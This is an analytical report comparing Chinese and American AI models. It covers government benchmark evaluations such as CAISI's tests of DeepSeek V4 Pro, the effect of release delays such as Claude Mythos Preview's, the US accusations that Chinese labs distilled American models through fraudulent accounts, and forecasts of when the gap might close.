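| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Artificial Analysis index, same score | 3.4 months |
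| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | ECI, three methods | 4.4 to 6.1 months |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the American frontier | Artificial Analysis index, three methods | 1.2 to 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Cybersecurity only | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed frontier | Artificial Analysis scores for comparisons over time | 93 days |
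| Stanford, via Caixin Global | March 2026 | Best American and Chinese models | Arena ratings | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | American and Chinese models | Percentage gap | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | American and Chinese models | Percentage gap | About 3% |

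## Why do government and non-public tests find a larger gap?

US government testers found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind. Epoch's index gives almost the same lag as the government tests, so DeepSeek's figure is the outlier. Chinese models can look nearly level with American ones on the benchmarks their developers choose to publish, yet fall well short on others. Some of these other benchmarks are non-public, meaning that testers withhold the tasks so that developers cannot train on them.

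### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the nine are non-public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI used a set that only a few outsiders may have seen.

| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
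|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (non-public) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (non-public) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
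| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All five | CAISI's overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

Most of DeepSeek's deficit against GPT-5.5 comes from three benchmarks. It trailed by 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. CTF-Archive-Diamond is a set of 285 hacking challenges, and CAISI estimated the score from a sample of them. On the other six benchmarks, DeepSeek never trailed by more than seven points.

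The near-parity in mathematics is weak evidence of equal ability, because the tests use high-school competition problems that are too easy for models this strong. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so DeepSeek's three-point deficit amounts to about one problem.

In CAISI's overall rating, GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (the rule that 200 points triple the odds is a rounded version of this). The ratio between the two models' odds is therefore

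10^(460/400) ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, and about 61% of harder tasks that DeepSeek has a one-in-ten chance of solving. Given the margins of error on the two ratings, the true ratio could be from about 11 to 18. The percentages in the table differ by less than this ratio might suggest because benchmarks also include tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail.

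CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a rating of 800, which makes it about as capable as GPT-5, released in August 2025. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro had matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's rating for Opus 4.6 is 199 points higher than for V4 Pro, which means Opus 4.6 has about three times the odds of solving any given task.

### Objections to CAISI's figure

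CAISI has a stake in the result because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and part of its job is to help keep America ahead in AI. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

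Outsiders also can't repeat the whole evaluation. Withholding PortBench's tasks keeps developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. CAISI had not yet published a detailed description of the benchmark when it released the DeepSeek results.

Then there is the choice of benchmarks. Because CAISI weights the five domains equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table, the three benchmarks on which DeepSeek did worst carry half the weight among the nine. If CAISI had counted every benchmark equally, they would have carried a third, and the deficit would have been smaller. (CAISI also used some older benchmarks to fit its scale, so the actual weights are a little different.)

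CAISI took precautions against some of these problems. It fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check its set-up. These precautions make selective reporting or a badly configured model unlikely, but they don't show that the mix of benchmarks was fair. GPQA-Diamond is also a multiple-choice science test, so matching DeepSeek's score on it is little evidence that the set-up worked well for long agentic tasks.

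A better reason to trust the figure is that other testers have found similar gaps, Epoch with a different collection of benchmarks and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) with its own cybersecurity tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older on short tasks. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was new. CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese developers, such as its finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

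CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, but some readers thought it had found a widening gap. In May 2026 a user of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, linked to CAISI's evaluation under a headline that ended "with the gap widening". The user probably inferred this from the accompanying chart, which has a trend line for each country.

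### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI found a shorter lag, about six months, for the next Chinese model it tested. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2, from June 2026, as about equal to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Again the developer rated its model higher than CAISI did. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42%, well below the 60% of the older Opus 4.6.

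The fall in the lag from eight months for DeepSeek to six for GLM-5.2 may be partly due to a change of tests, so it doesn't show that Z.ai had done better than DeepSeek. On the eight benchmarks that both models took, their scores were almost the same, except that GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on CTF-Archive-Diamond. But the July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and add ExploitBench, which tests the writing of software exploits and which DeepSeek never took.

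CAISI has not published an overall rating of a Chinese model since then. Its assessments of Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in September cover only cybersecurity, and NIST's list of the centre's work in early December 2026 includes no newer Chinese model. (The centre has since changed its name, and NIST now abbreviates it as CAISSI.)

### Cybersecurity

Governments have tested Chinese models more thoroughly in cybersecurity than in any other domain. In UK AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier on a set of 70 short tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

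The institute treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance.

On the same simulation, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, Kimi scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%, but it reached the most severe type of exploit in none of the 41 tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best American models. The assessment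 is preliminary, and Kimi's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone.

These deficits look large for a lag of only a few months because the American frontier had just jumped. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations, followed in April, and UK AISI recorded some of the largest gains it had ever seen. A backward-looking gap measures only the time since the leader passed the follower's level, so it leaves out how far the leader has advanced since then. GLM-5.2 was thus about four months behind in cybersecurity at its release, even though CAISI scored it at 21% on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview at 57%.

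Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. It was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October, so Epoch's lag of six to seven months refers to it. Other testers also found a large improvement that still fell short of the American leaders:

- CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai.
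- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop exploits was more than double that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
- The security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack simulations at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though still behind the leading ones.

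All these comparisons leave out price. A full run of UK AISI's network simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which might make up for some of DeepSeek's weakness on tasks where a single success is enough.

### Mathematics, coding and vision

Harder mathematics shows a gap that CAISI's high-school problems can't. On FrontierMath, for example, Kimi K3 scores below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, but OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems, so the comparison with an OpenAI model is not perfectly neutral.

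The same Chinese model, Kimi K3, had no lag in some kinds of programming, according to scaling01. It ranked first on WebDev Arena, a test of building attractive web pages, ahead of Claude Fable 5. It matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which measures how well a model can speed up code that runs on graphics chips.

Epoch AI tested visual and spatial reasoning with 60 photos of IKEA furniture assembly and found open-weight models about seven months behind closed ones. That is a long lag in an area that Moonshot, at least, emphasizes. Of the 35 benchmarks it published for Kimi K3, 12 were visual. But few developers are likely to have prepared their models for furniture assembly, which may explain the lag.

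There is less evidence on long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, and it is older. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* points out that METR last tested a Chinese model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. Its time horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, though Sonnet was more than eight months older. The commenter also puts Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, ten months behind on ARC-AGI-2.

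### Training for the test, or a real difference?

A common explanation is that Chinese developers train their models towards public benchmarks, which raises scores without adding much skill. *How far behind are open models?* found longer lags on private tests than on public ones, as one would expect if that were happening. CAISI's two software benchmarks seem to fit as well. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by seven points on the public SWE-Bench Verified but by 34 on the non-public PortBench.

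However, GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model, scored almost the same as DeepSeek on both benchmarks, with 73% on the public one and 41% on the private one. Claude Opus 4.8 also dropped, from 87% to 61%. PortBench appears to be much harder, so it would separate strong models from weaker ones even if nobody had trained for SWE-Bench Verified.

Large gaps also appear on public benchmarks, including CTF-Archive-Diamond, which produced the widest gap in CAISI's table. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it solved 40% of the public hacking benchmark Cybench, compared with 74% for GPT-5. Yet it was only half a point behind on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

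None of this rules out some inflation. To measure it properly, a tester would have to give each model both the public and the withheld parts of the same benchmark, and CAISI's nine benchmarks include no such pair.

Chinese developers may instead have concentrated on making their models very good at a narrower range of work, chiefly programming. This would explain why Kimi K3 leads in web design but trails in research-level mathematics. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an independent programming benchmark, which also fits this explanation. A model that had only learned the popular tests would be unlikely to do so well there.

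GLM-5.3 also shows how quickly more training can fix a weakness. It has the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of the improvement to further training on a wider range of practice tasks, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. KrASIA adds that Z.ai did not train the model specifically for cybersecurity and thinks the skill came from longer and more varied programming work. The improvement was uneven, however. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 roughly matched its American competition on one security benchmark, CyberGym (84.5 to 83.8), but was far behind on another, ExploitBench (54.4 to 78.0).

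Narrow training is a less convincing explanation for the gap on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles need little specialised knowledge, or for the larger gaps on long tasks. Those look more like a difference in general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within four points of GPT-5.4 mini on seven of the eight benchmarks that CAISI gave to both. GPT-5.4 mini is weaker than frontier models but does well on easy tests, and the same is probably true of DeepSeek, although distillation from American models could also have raised its scores on familiar kinds of question.

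Most of the extra gap in the government's results is therefore probably real, and the benchmarks developers like to publish detect it poorly.

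## Do released models show the true distance?

The lags above compare models that outsiders could use or test, and most count from a release date. If American companies hold back finished models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer. Critics of the Chinese developers also point to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger one. Distillation doesn't make the present lag longer, because the lag measures what models can do, however they were trained. But if much of Chinese models' progress came from distilling American ones, the lag could grow once American companies cut off access.

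### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. It withheld the model from everyone else largely because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

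The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. That model, Claude Fable 5, shares one underlying model with the restricted Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic's joint system card, 2026). Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, and the company disabled both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

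Counting Mythos Preview from its first internal use barely changes Kimi K3's lag on ECI. The latest date on which American developers could have passed Kimi's level moves nine days earlier, from 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro was released, to 24 February.

On the Artificial Analysis index, the change is much larger. The first public model to beat Kimi K3 there was Fable 5, which was 37 days older. Mythos Preview would probably have beaten Kimi too, since scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161, one point above Fable 5's score at the time. In that case Kimi's lag was at least 3.3 months counting from April, or 4.7 months counting from February, instead of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Both figures are much closer to the ECI estimate of 4.4 to 5.3 months, so Anthropic's decision to withhold one model may explain part of the disagreement between the two indices.

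Anthropic published an unusual amount about Mythos Preview for a model it was withholding. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney argued in 2025 that American companies increasingly had systems well ahead of their public ones. Their example was a model that OpenAI did not plan to release for months, though it had already reached gold-medal level on the world's leading school mathematics competition. In July 2026, scaling01 presumed that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had already finished training, although neither was public when Kimi K3 came out.

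### Delays on both sides

Even a model intended for the public can wait months for release. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put the wait between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February.

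Cloutier and colleagues give these figures to answer an objection to their finding that open models were catching up faster than before. A sceptic could say that American companies now spend longer on safety testing, which gives followers more time. They respond that such delays are "not a new phenomenon". Two models are a small sample, but the more recent delay is the shorter one, which supports them. However, their reply addresses only the trend. If American companies have always delayed releases for testing, release dates have always hidden part of their lead, and the lag could be longer than it looks in every year.

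How much longer depends on the difference between the two countries' delays:

lag between finished models = lag between released models + American delay − Chinese delay

Suppose American labs release a model 114 days after finishing it, and Chinese labs release one after 30 days. A five-month lag between releases would then mean a lag of nearly eight months between finished models. If both delays were 114 days, the release lag would need no correction.

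The 30-day figure is only an illustration, because there is little evidence about how long Chinese developers delay their releases. scaling01 guesses that more thorough American safety testing could add about a month to the lag. Chinese developers also have a reason to release quickly. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, writes in his article on Kimi K3 that they first published their models to win users, attention and feedback. But they don't release every model immediately. Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8 in the days after Kimi K3's launch and released it in early August, so it probably had a working version at least two weeks before the public did.

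The best-documented Chinese delay, that of DeepSeek V4, happened before the model was finished, so it counts as part of the lag. Lawfare reports that V4 came out late because DeepSeek tried and failed to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips before going back to Nvidia's. DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 about three to six months behind the leading models, longer than the two months implied by the benchmarks it chose.

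### When will a Chinese model match Mythos Preview?

In July, scaling01 forecast when Chinese developers would reach Mythos Preview's level by extending the trend in their ECI scores to 161. This report counts the gap from April, when Mythos Preview was released to selected organisations, to the forecast date.

| Trend extended | Central date | 90% range | Months after 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
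| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 | 8.6 |
| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 | 8.8 |
| All Chinese developers | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 | 11.0 |

The target is uncertain. Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's score only on its own version of the index, so analysts had to convert it, and scaling01's 90% interval runs from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year, a true score of 166 would delay the date by more than four months.

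The choice of starting date matters about as much. If a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview on 23 December, it would be 6.5 months behind the public release of Fable 5 in June, 8.6 months behind the April release and 9.9 months behind the first internal use in February. The June date is the right one for comparing what customers in each country can buy, while the February date is better for comparing what each country's developers can build. However, the version that Anthropic's staff received in February may have been weaker than the one the company tested for the April release.

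The forecast's central dates had not yet arrived by early December, but the newest Chinese models suggest that those dates were roughly right or slightly too late. In Epoch AI's September data, no Chinese model had reached the target, and Kimi K3 was about five points behind Fable 5. But Kimi K3.1 Pro, from 23 October, drew level with Fable 5.1 in Raschka's comparison. On that evidence, Moonshot needed about six and a half months from April to match a model of Mythos Preview's general ability, less than the low end of scaling01's range. But Kimi has compared better on the Artificial Analysis scores than on ECI, so the match on ECI could well come later.

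Lambert, writing in Interconnects, did not expect an open-weight model comparable to Mythos in 2026. He had spoken to most of the leading Chinese developers and thought they lacked the resources to scale up their training as the big American companies had. The evidence is mixed in cybersecurity, Mythos Preview's great strength. Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score for its open-weight GLM-5.3 that is close to the one CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, but the two organizations may have run the benchmark differently.

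### The accusations of distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

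In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' outputs, according to Just Security. The same month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two senators, involving 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts in just over six weeks, according to Euronext (2026).

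The US government made the same accusation on 23 April. In a White House memorandum, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that campaigns using tens of thousands of accounts "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six companies, adding Z.ai and StepFun to the four that Anthropic had accused. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also claimed that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training cost as $5.6 million, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*.

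China's foreign ministry called the September accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to its own science and technology. The Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had told the Americans they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. In these replies, officials denied wrongdoing more clearly than they denied that the companies collected the outputs.

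The charge of a double standard has some merit. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points out that Stanford and Berkeley researchers trained early open models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. It also cites Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The Cursor comparison is weaker, because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic had forbidden what it says the Chinese companies did.

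### Evidence that it happened

Some of the evidence comes from Chinese researchers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 paper, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. In a 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. The papers show that training on US models' output is common, but they mostly concern academic projects and small models, not the flagship models that determine how far China trails.

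For the leading developers, the evidence comes mainly from their American competitors and the US government. Anthropic has given fairly specific evidence. It says it traced accounts to Moonshot through data that matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check the records behind these claims, and Anthropic has an interest in them because it sells competing models and campaigns for tighter chip controls. Still, the detail makes it likely that at least some of the accused companies collected Claude's outputs in bulk.

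### How much did it help?

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but did not measure that part. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

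Lambert tried to estimate the scale of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, using Anthropic's February figures. He assumed each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to each company, including Alibaba, which Anthropic accused later.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Tokens implied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
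| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens of example answers to train Olmo 3, an American open model. He concluded that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to matter, while Moonshot and MiniMax had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. But volume is only a rough guide to how much the data helps, because researchers have often found that training on answers from a particular stronger model makes the weaker model worse. Choosing and filtering the data is itself a research problem.

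The number of alleged exchanges also matches the quality of the models poorly. MiniMax had almost four times as many exchanges as Moonshot, yet Moonshot built the stronger model. In July Lambert ranked Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba among the world's eight best developers, and left out MiniMax. DeepSeek had hardly any exchanges, but its V4 Pro scored about as well as GLM-5.2 on most of the tests CAISI gave both. This comparison is far from conclusive, since it covers only the traffic Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have relied on OpenAI's models instead.

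Lambert mainly argues that distillation helps most when a developer first teaches a model to imitate good answers, especially in a field where the developer has little data of its own. Imitation now accounts for a smaller share of a model's final performance, because the next stage, large-scale reinforcement learning, has grown. In that stage, the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts accordingly. Producing the attempts takes most of the compute, and the developer can't use Claude's instead because they have to be the model's own. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert accepts that Chinese developers have used Claude to grade attempts, but doubts that it helped much, because the scores are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use that way.

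He adds that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because it was available for only about three days in June and two weeks in July before Moonshot announced its model. Earlier Claude models could still have contributed. Lambert thinks Kimi K3 showed that distillation played at most a small part. Moonshot attributes a 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2 to changes in the model's architecture and training methods, and a developer can't copy an architecture by collecting a competitor's answers.

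Others think distillation contributed more. The Decoder (2026) suggests that Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This pattern fits Anthropic's account, in which Moonshot targeted coding, agentic work and vision, but the model would have the same strengths if Moonshot had simply concentrated its own training on those fields. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, calls the model "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is further behind in its initial training on raw text than in the later stages, where distillation would help most.

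Lambert's explanation of the training process is more persuasive than either side's general claims, although he builds open models and is sympathetic to them. Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time and money in some fields, but there is no good evidence that it produced most of their progress. To measure its contribution, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American outputs, and none of the accused companies has reason to publish such a test.

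### If American companies cut off access

Cutting off access completely would be hard. Chinese developers already reach Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to Anthropic. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Lambert thinks such distillation is almost impossible to prevent while American companies sell access to their best models through APIs. Withholding a model is more effective because nobody can distil a model they can't query, so the restrictions on Mythos Preview may have slowed developers trying to imitate it as well as its customers.

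If a cut-off did work, existing Chinese models would be as good as before, and only later progress could suffer. Suppose American developers gained 14 ECI points a year, and Chinese developers slowed from 14 to 12 without American outputs. The gap would then grow by two points a year, adding about 1.7 months to the lag each year the slowdown lasted.

Interconnected, a technology blog unrelated to Lambert's newsletter, expects the slowdown to be temporary and to hurt independent developers most. Large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi could draw on data from their own products, it says, and a growing Chinese data industry would supply the rest. Chinese developers could also learn from one another's open-weight models. Lambert notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and with downloaded weights a developer can see the probability the model gives to every next token,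 which closed models' APIs don't reveal. Learning from other Chinese models would help the weaker companies more than the leading one, which has no stronger Chinese model to learn from. Since the national lag depends on the best Chinese model, a cut-off could lengthen it even if most Chinese developers were hardly affected.

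## Is the gap closing?

China narrowed the gap quickly in 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but has not clearly narrowed it further since. Its lag fell from 14 months in May 2024 to under four when DeepSeek-V3 came out that December, but averaged six to seven months from January to August 2026. Chinese developers have been catching up faster on tests that focus on coding and agentic work, and one projection shows them overtaking American developers on those tests in 2027.

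### From years to months

Personal estimates of the gap have fallen the most. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese startup 01.AI, has put the lag at three to four years for late 2022 and six months for 2026. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, estimates that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and is now two to three months behind.

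Measurements don't show such a large change. Epoch AI's data start in January 2023, just too late to check Lee's first figure directly. If China had been three years behind in late 2022 and then kept pace with the United States, it would have reached GPT-4's level only in 2026, but a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024. Zhang's starting point also looks too high, since the longest lag Epoch AI found was 14 months.

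By 2025, most estimates of the lag were in months. In May, the security research company Recorded Future (2025) put it at three to six months, using public ratings like Arena's. Heim (2025), in *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*, predicted that China would probably match American models before the end of the year. It did not do so on ECI, where no Chinese model passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until January 2026. By then OpenAI had released better models. Heim's main argument, that America's real advantage lay in its total computing power, did not depend on the forecast.

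### What people in the industry say

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its April model, says that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks and fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. From this the company inferred a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". The two models that V4 Pro beat were then between four and five months old, and GPT-5.4 was seven weeks old, so DeepSeek's estimate of the lag was, if anything, longer than its scores implied.

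But that estimate covers only reasoning. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, V4 Pro did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was almost seven months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. This implies a lag of five to seven months, not far from the eight that CAISI measured.

ChinaTalk wrote in *DeepSeek V4* (2026) that the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted, and expected Chinese developers to fall further back because they lacked computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations saw no evidence that the gap was shrinking, because DeepSeek's figure was broadly in line with existing estimates of about seven months.

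Opinions at American organisations mostly fall in the same range. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had yet to show they could push beyond the frontier. Nathan Lambert estimates the gap at three to five months. Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). It was then arguing for tighter export controls, and a fast-closing gap helps that argument.

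Some Chinese researchers are more pessimistic. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that most speakers on a January 2026 panel doubted that China would take the lead soon. American companies have the chips and money to pursue several lines of research at once, and may never disclose some of them, so their real lead could be larger than it looks. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of Z.ai, said early in 2026 that the gap might be "actually widening". Tang had little commercial reason to flatter Z.ai's American competitors, although such a warning can help win support at home.

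In June 2026, Shen's *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* reported another opinion, that China was "100 days behind". The table lists the opinions beside the main measurements.

| Period | Source | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Kai-Fu Lee | 3 to 4 years | Opinion |
| Before DeepSeek emerged | Zhang Yaqin | 2 to 3 years | Opinion |
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average | Measurement (ECI) |
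| May 2025 | Recorded Future | 3 to 6 months | Measurement (public ratings) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek, on V4 Pro | 3 to 6 months | Developer's inference from reasoning benchmarks |
| April 2026 | CAISI, on V4 Pro | 8 months | Measurement (nine benchmarks) |
| June 2026 | Shen | 100 days | Opinion |
| January to August 2026 | Calculation from Epoch AI's scores | 6.0 to 7.3 months on average | Measurement (ECI) |
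| 2026 | Kai-Fu Lee | 6 months | Opinion |
| October 2026 | Zhang Yaqin | 2 to 3 months | Opinion |

The ECI measurements suggest that most of the narrowing happened before 2025. Early opinions put the gap at much longer than Epoch ever measured, while most opinions from 2026 put it at less than the broad measurements do. People who remember a gap of years and now see one of months naturally conclude that it is closing fast.

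### Three eras of models

Cloutier and colleagues object to drawing one trend through the whole period, because a benchmark separates good models from bad ones only until developers have learned to do well on it. In their August 2026 study for SemiAnalysis, they divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. Within each era, they set the best result to 100, scored the other models relative to it and averaged the scores, giving each benchmark equal weight. Then they measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era.

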